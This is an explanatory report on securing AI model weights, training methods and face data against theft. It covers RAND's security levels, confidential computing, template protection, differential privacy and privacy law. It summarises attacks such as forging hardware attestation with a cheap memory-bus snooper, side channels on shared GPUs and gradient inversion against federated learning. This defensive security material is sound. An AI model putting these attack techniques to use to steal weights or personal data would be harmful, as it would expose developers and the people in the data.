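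An intelligence service can also set its match threshold using only one portrait of each person. With 10,000 people, it can make about 50 million comparisons between different faces. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would expect about 50 false matches, enough to see whether a threshold that works well at home gives too many errors abroad.

No intelligence service is publicly known to have stolen face images to train a model. The nearest example is Perceptics, a US border contractor, but it wanted travellers' pictures for a commercial product, so the case shows only that such pictures are valuable to developers.

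### Are public photographs enough?

Clearview built a gallery of more than three billion faces without breaking into anyone's files. A hostile service could do the same, and it may need only one old picture to identify someone. Cunliffe warns that a forgotten graduation photograph on a classmate's blog could expose an intelligence officer's cover. Because so many faces can be collected this way, there is good reason to doubt that a stolen set of ordinary portraits would add much to what a service could already gather on most people.

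Public photographs are less reliable for identifying people who are hiding something. An intelligence officer can delete an account or create a false one, and a photograph under the false name only supports the cover story. A licensing authority has usually checked the name against other documents. It may also have a photograph from before the person became an intelligence officer, and the officer cannot remove that photograph from a stolen copy of the records.

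Job records are even scarcer. An intelligence service can do little with a name unless it also knows that the person is a soldier, a judge or a technician who helps undercover officers. Even official records can be wrong. A former Afghan commander told Human Rights Watch that he had registered for his identity card as a farmer because he feared the Taliban would get the data. Five judges had also hidden their profession.

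When an official list is nearly complete, a missing name can also be informative. Corera's method for finding CIA officers worked only because ordinary diplomats should have been in the OPM files. Absence from social media wouldn't support the same conclusion. A thief can also search a stolen gallery in private, whereas a company such as Clearview logs its customers' searches.

Public photographs make stolen ones less valuable, but they do not replace verified names, jobs and older pictures. A service that already has a large collection of public photographs may gain more from a staff list with few photographs than from millions of extra faces.

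### How services adapt

One response is to use fewer aliases. Michael Ross, a former Mossad officer whom Cunliffe cites, suggests using one identity in each country. That works only while countries keep their biometric records separate. Two countries that share data, or a thief who has stolen from both, can find the same face under different names.

An officer can also travel under their real name. Nigel Inkster, a former deputy head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, thinks officers will soon be unable to adopt different identities plausibly. A real name comes with a convincing past and needs no false documents. But if an operation goes wrong, the officer cannot return under another name, and the real history gives investigators more to examine.

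Avoiding large airports gives an intelligence officer limited protection, because an officer posing as a business traveller will usually stay in a hotel that checks passports and may compare them with immigration records. Services can make a false identity more believable by building up its online activity, but they have to start years before the officer travels.

Some services try to change the records. A former CIA officer told Wired that the agency was preparing to recruit foreigners with access to immigration databases. The investigative group Bellingcat alleged that Russia's FSB pressured a contractor in 2015 to create a backdoor into Britain's visa network. The British government denies that the Russian officers who poisoned Sergei Skripal in 2018 got their visas that way.

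Changing a live database does not alter copies already stolen. It could even make matters worse, because a rival with an old copy and a new one could compare them and see which records had changed.

Biometric Update's *Biometrics in warfare, surveillance raise new oversight challenges* reports that the Congressional Research Service has suggested that lawmakers ask whether US military and intelligence agencies are adapting their methods to constant biometric surveillance. Odin, a US research programme, is looking for automated ways to detect attempts to fool biometric systems. These would help border posts, but would make undercover work harder if other countries adopted them.

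Officers can also meet their sources less often and communicate online instead. This keeps both away from street cameras but makes them depend on the security of the software. When China exploited the flaw in the CIA's communication system, it imprisoned or killed dozens of people.

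## How are models protected against theft?

A developer protecting a model's weights has to decide which attackers to stop, because each stronger class of attacker costs much more to keep out. RAND built its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, around that choice, with one level for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND drew up the lists of measures with its experts as a rough guide to the minimum each level needs, and warns against treating them as a complete standard.

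### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs, encrypted weights, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights on servers only, never laptops; hardware login keys; outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, two-person approval, staff screening |
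| SL4 | Most operations by state agencies | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice that any company could follow, and RAND's experts largely agreed on them. At SL2, the developer keeps track of every copy of the weights, because a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

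Under SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. They can use software that the security team has checked, such as a program that accepts text and returns text. They can also run their own code on a closed machine that releases only a small quota of data, or work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connections and where nobody may carry a storage device in or out. RAND would let at most 100 people use the closed machine, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies of the weights. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings usually give users full access to the weights, so their current use would break these rules.

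The permitted software needs careful checking because even a function that returns a single weight, which looks harmless, could be run a trillion times to copy the whole model. At least two people therefore have to approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a wait of about 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve one overnight.

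RAND also recommends testing the system by having outsiders attack it. At SL3, the developer gives a skilled external team its designs, its code and an employee's login to see what an insider could do. At SL4, another team starts from where the weights are stored and looks for ways to get them out, while a test program inside the protected area repeatedly tries to contact the internet.

The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one in three chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 9 with two layers, 1 in 81 with four and about 1 in 6,600 with eight. These odds hold only if the layers don't share a weakness, such as a single administrator's account that can switch off all eight.

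RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues estimate in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need help from national security agencies, which can run secure sites and investigate foreign spies.

### How confidential computing works

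Encrypting stored weights protects them only until somebody runs the model. The computer must then decrypt them into memory, where anyone who controls its operating system can read them. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model inside an isolated part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe such a system, built from Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. A model's owner could use it as follows:

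1. The processor creates a sealed virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the computer's main operating system never holds.
2. As software loads into the sealed machine, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip should have, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. This proof of what is running is called attestation.
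4. The owner's server checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program. Only then does it send the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The sealed machine decrypts the weights and runs the model. The hardware encrypts whatever passes between the processor and the GPUs, or from one GPU to another.

An intruder who takes over the main operating system, or a cloud company's own administrator, should then see only encrypted data. But attestation proves only which program is running, not that the program is safe. An approved program with a flaw that lets a user print out the weights will still pass every check. RAND therefore wants the sealed machine to run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers. It also wants the hardware to generate the decryption key internally and never release it, so that there would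 be no key on another server for a thief to steal.

The protection no longer slows models much. Asad and Grunseid tested the same machine with confidential computing on and off, and found that it slowed well-configured models by about 1 to 3 percent when they answered users. Standard software lost 30 to 40 percent of its speed in some settings because the processor sends the GPU many small jobs, and each one takes about 12 microseconds longer over an encrypted channel. In one test, a single step went from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers bundled the step's 181 jobs into one, it went only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Training on eight GPUs was still 10 to 13 percent slower because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

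Both authors work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure, but they explain their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

### Breaking the seal

An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to break that security cheaply. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack became public in October 2025, weeks after two others, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on an older type of memory.

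The recorded data is encrypted, but the same data in the same memory location always produces the same scrambled text, so someone watching can tell when a value repeats without being able to read it. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to work out the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation, which let them sign a false report for any computer. They also passed the GPU check while running unprotected programs, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from another machine as their own. A dishonest data centre operator could trick a model's owner in the same way into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

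Intel and AMD do not consider physical attacks something their products should prevent, and Intel has said it can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. As a partial remedy, the model's owner can send keys only to processors known to be in a guarded building. But the owner then has to place some trust in the guards and operators, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

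Some attacks don't need physical access. AMD's system derives signing keys by repeatedly applying a one-way calculation to a secret in the chip, and newer software gets a key from an earlier step. Old software with known flaws should therefore be unable to calculate the key for a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the original secret from the first generation of AMD chips with this design, using software alone. Whoever has that secret can calculate every signing key and make an outdated machine appear fully updated. The attacker must already control the host computer, but confidential computing is meant to protect against such an attacker.

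Side channels are another weakness. *PAGE404* (2026) describes how one customer of a shared NVIDIA GPU could spy on another's activity through data transfers between CPU and GPU memory. The spy could learn something even about a customer using only the CPU. The attack reveals what kind of work is running but does not copy a model's weights. A developer can avoid it by not sharing machines with outsiders, as RAND requires at SL3.

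Combining two protected chips also gives attackers more targets. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists the sealed virtual machine, the GPU and the link between them as separate targets. New designs don't necessarily cover all three. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest a processor and GPU together, assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and leaves out side channels and physical attacks.

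Confidential computing is still worth having against a remote intruder or a curious cloud administrator, and its overhead is only 1 to 3 percent. It is much weaker against a state that can get a technician into the building. RAND's SL4 requires sealed hardware to resist physical attacks, and the machines that Chuang and colleagues broke would not qualify.

### A vault that runs the model

Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated device, called a secure weight module, that would run a model without revealing its weights. It resembles banks' hardware security modules, which use encryption keys without revealing them.

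The device would store the weights in a memory that it can write only once. A separate memory would hold the user's input, the intermediate results and the answer, and fixed circuits between the two memories would give the weights no path out. The device would have no operating system or drivers to attack, and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to run the model on some input. If someone tried to open it, it would erase its secrets. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple chip meets its security guarantees, which is probably impractical for a general-purpose GPU.

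Most of the technology needed for a hardware security module that protects AI models doesn't exist yet. Existing modules contain fairly simple chips, while this one would need the power of a full GPU inside a tamper-resistant case. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years from production. Leading firms told them that developing resistance to state attackers alone would take 18 months to four years. Enough of a model's answers can also reveal information about it, and nobody has worked out how to keep that leakage within a safe limit. The experts the researchers consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective.

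The module would also protect only finished models, because weights change constantly during training and researchers need to examine and adjust them. A thief who couldn't open the module would try to steal a training checkpoint instead.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Better training methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. These methods need a different kind of protection from model weights. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to cover them, with five "insight security levels" that add to the measures for weights.

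Training methods are harder to protect than weights. Weights are one large file that a company can keep on a few servers, while a training method may appear in code on a programmer's laptop, internal documentation, slides shown to executives and chat discussions, and several people will also know it by heart. Some of the most important ideas take only a few sentences to explain, so limits on outgoing data can't keep them from leaking. The company also can't stop its researchers from talking to each other without stopping the research.

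The main defence is to reduce how many people know each secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent if 500 people know it, but 4 percent if only 20 do.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose stricter limits on access to sensitive work at each level. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, with lists of who may enter each one and labels on every file. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption, and employees face limits on foreign travel, remote work and what they post online. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments or work on the secrets remotely, and some staff might live on site.

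AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. Level 4 therefore bans assistants that run on outside servers, and an internal one would need the same access limits as the employee using it.

Experts with a background in ordinary computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The experts agreed more about the drawbacks of strict compartments, which make it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from different areas, as they often do to make progress. A company may reasonably decide to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2, although stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

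### What developers promise

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In these documents, companies describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models, usually by promising stronger protection once a model passes a threshold of danger. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

Anthropic raised its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The new measures included two-person approval for access to weights and the limits on outgoing data described earlier. Anthropic designed them to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which refers to RAND's scale, recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

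Gekker and colleagues report that the leading developers all consider confidential computing important. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, Anthropic has co-written a paper on how to run models using it, and Google DeepMind's framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. These plans and partnerships don't show how much of any company's computing is protected today.

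Outsiders can check very little about how a model is protected. Gekker and colleagues write that companies and regulators lack practical ways to verify whether anyone meets the existing standards, and that experts don't agree on what to test. Attestation could help because it lets an outsider confirm what software a machine is running, but it can't rule out an unprotected copy of the weights on another machine.

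Secrecy makes verification even harder, because a developer can't publish the details of its defences without helping attackers. RAND's SL4 treats those details as sensitive. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving trusted inspectors access instead. One precedent is the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers and would profit from more auditing. The proposal still addresses a real gap, since a company's own description of its security is weak evidence that it works.

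### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

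The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code lists measures against these attackers, such as encrypting stored weights, restricting access to the weights and having outsiders test the defences. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still satisfy the Act another way.

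California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft. The law's main duties, including this one, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

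SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company with modest defences can comply by describing them honestly and keeping to them. A developer has to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might never have to be reported. The European duty is worded more strongly, but it leaves the regulator to decide much of what "adequate" means. Neither law requires any of RAND's levels by name.

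### Is the highest level worth its cost?

RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impossible.

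If researchers can run most experiments through a program that never reveals the weights, a company can cut the number of people with direct access without stopping their work. Other drawbacks of tight security are harder to avoid. A completely isolated network can't serve the public, and RAND said that running a commercial model at SL5 would need new hardware.

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow research. Confidential computing causes a small, known loss of speed, but the restrictions on people would probably slow research more, and estimates of that slowdown rest on expert opinion. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to stop short of SL5 even if it would benefit society. A developer pays the full price of each extra layer of security, while much of the benefit goes to a country that wants to keep the model from its rivals. This is an argument for public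 funding or a rule that binds all competitors equally.

A developer can use different security levels for different models. SL5 makes little sense for a model that is no more capable than those anyone can download for free. It makes more sense for a future model that could do serious damage if stolen, but the five-year lead time means work on buildings and hardware would have to start before anyone knew whether such a model was coming.

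### What if a free model is only months behind?

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best private ones, which weakens the case for expensive protection. If a free model will be as good in six months, stealing today's best model gives the thief a six-month lead. RAND accepts this argument in the extreme case, and sees no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one can be downloaded.

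Six months can still be a large lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods have the same effect each year as tripling computing power, while the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together, these raise effective computing power fifteenfold a year, or nearly fourfold in six months. Such an advantage could greatly help a state find software flaws before its rivals, and the state would never fall behind if it stole each new model as it appeared.

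Weak security may partly explain a small gap between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic and US agencies allege that distillation has taken place, and if it helped open-weight developers catch up, better protection might widen the gap. Guarding the weights alone would not, because distillation doesn't need them.

A hospital's fine-tuned model or a watchlist model may be no more capable than a free one, but its weights can still expose the people in its training data. RAND designed its security levels for frontier models, but a hospital or police force could use the cheaper measures from SL2 and SL3 to protect a model like this, starting by limiting who can copy it to a short list of people.

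## How can training data and face data be stored so that a theft exposes less?

Some intruders will get past any defense, so an operator also has to limit what they can steal. The most reliable way is to delete data early or never collect it. An operator that has to keep face data can store it in a form that is nearly useless without a separate key. Training data needs another kind of protection, because a model can leak records long after its developer deleted them.

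### Keeping less

A company that runs 700,000 identity checks a day, about IDScan's rate, holds about 770 million records if it keeps each one for three years, 21 million if it keeps them for 30 days, and fewer than 500 if it keeps them for 60 seconds. An intruder who stays for months can still copy new records as they arrive, but can't copy those the company deleted before the break-in.

Companies' published policies on how long they keep face data differ widely. GBG, a British identity-checking company, says in its *Biometrics Notice* that it deletes face templates immediately or within 60 seconds. By default, it keeps photographs for up to 31 days, or up to a year in one product, and some customers can change the period. Entrust, a competitor, keeps biometric data for up to a year and photographs and videos for up to three years. Amazon's *About Facial Data* sets a two-year limit for face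 data but allows longer for the images it was taken from.

Deleting photographs would protect people better than deleting templates, because a thief who has the photographs can make new templates from them with a free model. However, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a face from a template.

A company may not need to store face data if people carry their own templates. In *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, compared ways for airports to recognise passengers at bag drops and boarding gates. It accepted in principle storing a template only on the passenger's phone, or in a central database where only the passenger holds the key to it. It rejected databases whose keys the airport or airline holds, even if the airport deletes the data within 48 hours, because one breach could expose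 every passenger.

A smart card can also do the matching itself. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a card that stores a template of 64 or 128 bits and returns only yes or no. In a small test on photographs of 55 people, the 64-bit version recognised 84 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 percent, and 71 percent at 0.1 percent. Systems with full-size templates are much more accurate. Neither a card nor a phone can show that one person has enrolled under two names, because that requires a search through many faces.

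### Why identity firms keep the pictures

Fraud detection is a legitimate reason to keep face data, because comparing faces can reveal that one person has applied under two names. Entrust checks whether it has verified the same person before. Stripe, a payments company, keeps biometric data for a year to look for fraud across its collection of photo IDs, according to its *Consent to use your information*. Face templates are enough for this work, so it doesn't require keeping a full scan of everyone's licence.

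Firms also keep records in case of a dispute or an audit, and Thomson Reuters advises companies to create audit trails for this purpose. But these records can be stolen. In 2025, hackers broke into a supplier that helped Discord, a chat platform, review appeals about users' ages. The Record reports that the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. If the supplier had kept only a note of each decision, the breach would have exposed much less.

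Some firms want the pictures for training as well. Entrust lists improving its service among its purposes, while Stripe asks for separate permission.

Organisations often keep personal data without ever having decided to. *The Expedia breach shows why companies must stop holding data* (Ananthanpillai, 2026) describes a staffing firm that found about 180,000 records of applicants and workers in its systems. More than half concerned people who had left years earlier or whom it had never hired, and the firm had copied sensitive files to at least four suppliers. Ananthanpillai does not name the firm, and he discloses that his own company sells identity checks that avoid storing documents. He also cites TSA PreCheck, a US scheme for faster airport screening that he helped develop. Checkpoint officers see only that a traveller is approved, and the background file stays with the authority that did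 the vetting.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) tell identity providers to process only the data they need and to publish how long they keep biometric data. The guidelines set no maximum retention period, so a provider can keep biometric data for a long time and still comply if it publishes the period and no law forbids it.

### Templates that an operator can replace

*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three requirements that the international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets for protected templates. Irreversibility means that recovering the face from a protected template must be infeasible. Unlinkability means that nobody should be able to tell that two protected templates belong to the same person. Renewability means that the operator must be able to cancel a template and make a new one from the same face.

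PolyProtect, a method from the Idiap Research Institute, tries to meet all three with a secret key. The key consists of five multipliers c, whole numbers between −50 and 50, and five exponents e, the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. The system takes five numbers v from the ordinary template and turns them into one:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅.

It then moves along the template and repeats the calculation. If the groups of five don't overlap, 512 numbers shrink to 103. Changing the key changes the result. In a shorter example, the numbers 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 with multipliers 10, −20 and 30 and exponents 2, 1 and 3 give 0.4 + 2 + 0.81 = 3.21. With multipliers −5, 40 and 10 and exponents 1, 3 and 2, they give −0.14. An operator whose database leaks can therefore choose new keys and issue templates that don't match the stolen ones.

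If a thief steals the keys along with the protected face templates, the protection depends on how hard the formula is to reverse. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) explains that when keys are chosen at random, an attacker with full knowledge of the system can sometimes recover a close approximation of the original template. The remedy is to test each candidate key with an attack before using it, and discard any key for which the attack succeeds. This makes recovery much harder but has not been proven to prevent it, because the evidence comes from the failure of one kind of attack.

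Even a key that passes this test does not stop a thief who has the keys and the face recognition model from searching the stolen templates. The thief can transform a photograph of a suspect in the same way and look for a match. Replacing the keys after the theft protects the operator's new database, but the thief can still search the stolen copy with the old keys.

Unlinkability also makes duplicate enrolments harder to detect. If everyone has a different key, one person can enrol twice and the two templates will not match. Aid agencies want to prevent this because someone enrolled twice could collect two people's rations. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues therefore tested a single key for a whole system and found ways to choose one that resisted their attack for everybody enrolled. A single key lets the agency look for duplicates, but a thief also needs only that key to search the entire database.

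### Searching faces while they stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets an operator compare templates without decrypting them, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. For example, adding the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 gives an encrypted 7, which only the holder of the secret key can read.

Such arithmetic is slow, especially multiplication. Kim and colleagues reduce the work by simplifying each template. They replace the 341 of its 512 numbers that are furthest from zero with 1 or −1, according to sign, and set the rest to zero. Comparing two templates then takes only additions and subtractions. One server stores the encrypted templates and calculates encrypted scores. A second server, which holds the secret key, decrypts the scores and reports the best match if it passes the threshold.

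| Search of one million templates | Time | Storage | People correctly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.063 seconds | 2 GB | 96.4% |
| IDFace, fastest setting | 0.126 seconds | 4.1 GB | 95.2% |
| IDFace, slower setting | 0.753 seconds | 6.6 GB | 96.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test on IJB-C, a collection of difficult photographs, with false alarms in 1 percent of searches. The times come from searches on random numbers instead of real templates, which should make little difference to speed. An earlier method, HERS, took 49 seconds for the same search, and the researchers estimate that one older design would have taken more than three days. Slow searching is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a gallery of this size unencrypted.

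The scheme doesn't protect the database from a thief who also takes the secret key, because the key decrypts every template. An intruder who controls the first server also sees each new search template as it arrives, because Kim and colleagues encrypt the gallery but not the face the operator is searching for. If the operator keeps the original photographs on the same network, a thief can steal those instead.

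### Limiting what a model learns from one record

Differential privacy deals with leaks through a trained model. It requires that adding or removing any one record should hardly change the probability of any result. Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, M is the training method and S is any set of possible models. The method is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

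A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The second number, δ, allows for a tiny probability that the first limit fails. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the leading way to train such models, which Google and Meta have used. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer picks a random batch of training examples and calculates each one's gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example.
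2. The developer shrinks, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. The developer adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. The developer divides the total by the expected batch size and uses the result to adjust the weights.

Clipping ensures that no example has a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

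The definition also limits membership inference, however clever the attack. Leaving out δ, the share of members that an attacker finds can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate:

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4 percent of members at that rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Real attacks usually do worse than the limit, so training with ε = 8 may still help in practice, but its mathematical guarantee is very weak.

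A differential privacy guarantee for face data can apply to each photograph or to each person. If a person has ten photographs in the data, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each photograph weakens to ε = 10 for the person. Someone who worries about being on a watchlist needs a guarantee that covers all their photographs together.

None of this protects a copied dataset. If an intruder takes the photographs themselves, the noise in the model's training makes no difference.

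### What the noise costs

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that this training method reaches 56.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1. Ordinary training reaches about 95 percent on the same pictures. The paper's own method reaches 83 percent but protects only the pictures, not their labels. In a face recognition dataset, the label is the person's identity, which may need protection most.

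The loss can be much smaller on easier tasks. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports a drop of about 2 percent on UTKFace, a set of faces labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. A face recognition model would probably lose more, because telling thousands of people apart is far harder than sorting faces into a few groups. The loss also depends on the training settings. On CelebA, *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that some settings that worked well in ordinary training gave much worse accuracy, and larger gaps between groups, once the developer added clipping and noise.

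Differential privacy conflicts with the basic purpose of a classifier that names particular people, because the classifier has to learn what each person looks like and a strict privacy guarantee for each person prevents that. Differential privacy is better suited to a model that computes templates, which needs to learn how faces differ in general but doesn't need to retain details of the individuals in its training data.

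This kind of training also makes language models less capable. Google reported that VaultGemma, which it trained this way and released in 2025, was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

### Training without gathering the data

In federated learning, several hospitals or phones train one model without pooling their data. Each participant calculates an update from its own records and sends only that update to a central server, which averages the updates. A thief has no central dataset to steal, but each participant still has to protect its own records, and the finished model can leak.

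The updates can also leak training data. In a gradient inversion attack, the server starts with a random picture, calculates the update it would produce, and adjusts the picture until its update matches the client's. When two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital, Swedish regulators concluded that the updates might reveal patients' information. The project ended after its pilot.

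Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, think such attacks are improbable against modern image models, even when an update comes from a single picture. Their attack was stronger than earlier ones but still failed on realistic model designs. Most of the team works for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software. Their conclusion assumes that the server follows the rules and has no image generator trained on similar pictures.

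*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption and extends the first. It studies a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, so each update contains less information. The server chose a model design with extra trainable values that record where each patch of the picture belongs. Together with an image generator, these values reduced the pixel error of reconstructed CelebA faces roughly sixfold, compared with the same attack without them.

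The two findings are compatible. The server normally chooses the model's design, and the extra values also improve accuracy, so clients would have little reason to object. Federated learning is therefore reasonable protection if the clients trust whoever runs the server. If they don't, they can add noise to their updates or use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates.

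### Faces of people who do not exist

A developer can also train on synthetic, computer-generated faces. Models trained on some recent synthetic sets outperform models trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces, according to *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. CASIA-WebFace is a modest standard because it has about half a million photographs, while the recognition model in Kim and colleagues' tests was trained on 12 million.

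A generator of synthetic faces has to learn from real ones, and some of those can reappear in its output. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared six synthetic datasets with the photographs used to train their generators and found leaked samples in all six, some of which seemed to show people the generator had memorised. The search picked out the closest pairs, so it shows that leaks happen but not how common they are. Some resemblance is inevitable because unrelated people can look alike.

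Synthetic faces still reduce the harm from a theft, because most of the pictures don't show an identifiable person and none are labeled with real names. But the developer should delete the generator's training photographs or guard them as carefully as any other face data.

### Why nobody can recall MS-Celeb-1M

Some of those real photographs come from datasets that their owners have withdrawn. In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs from the web, showing roughly 100,000 people. Despite its name, the dataset included journalists, academics and activists, few of whom knew about it. Microsoft took it down in 2019, after the Financial Times reported on it.

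By then researchers and companies in many countries had copies. Others had cleaned up the data and shared it under new names, such as MS1MV2. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers kept using the data after Microsoft withdrew it. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that the makers of one synthetic face dataset used MS1MV2 in training, so the dataset's pictures of supposedly invented people may contain traces of the original photographs.

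Withdrawal only stops new downloads from the official source. For the people in the pictures, publishing a dataset is as permanent as a theft.

### Duties under the GDPR and BIPA

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An organisation that qualifies for an exception must collect no more data than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary and protect it in proportion to the risk. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

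Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a private company to tell people in writing why it is collecting a scan of their face and for how long, and to get their written consent. The company must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data.

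BIPA has had a large effect because individuals can sue. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about tagging faces in photographs. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one payment for repeated collection of the same data. The law exempts government agencies and many financial companies.

The GDPR and BIPA both treat photographs more leniently than templates. Under the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when somebody processes it with technology that can identify the person. BIPA's definition leaves out photographs but covers scans of face geometry. A company that deletes its templates and keeps the pictures may therefore reduce its legal risk more than it reduces the danger to its customers.

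### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company, over allegations that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the templates it had made without consent, and any models it had developed with them.

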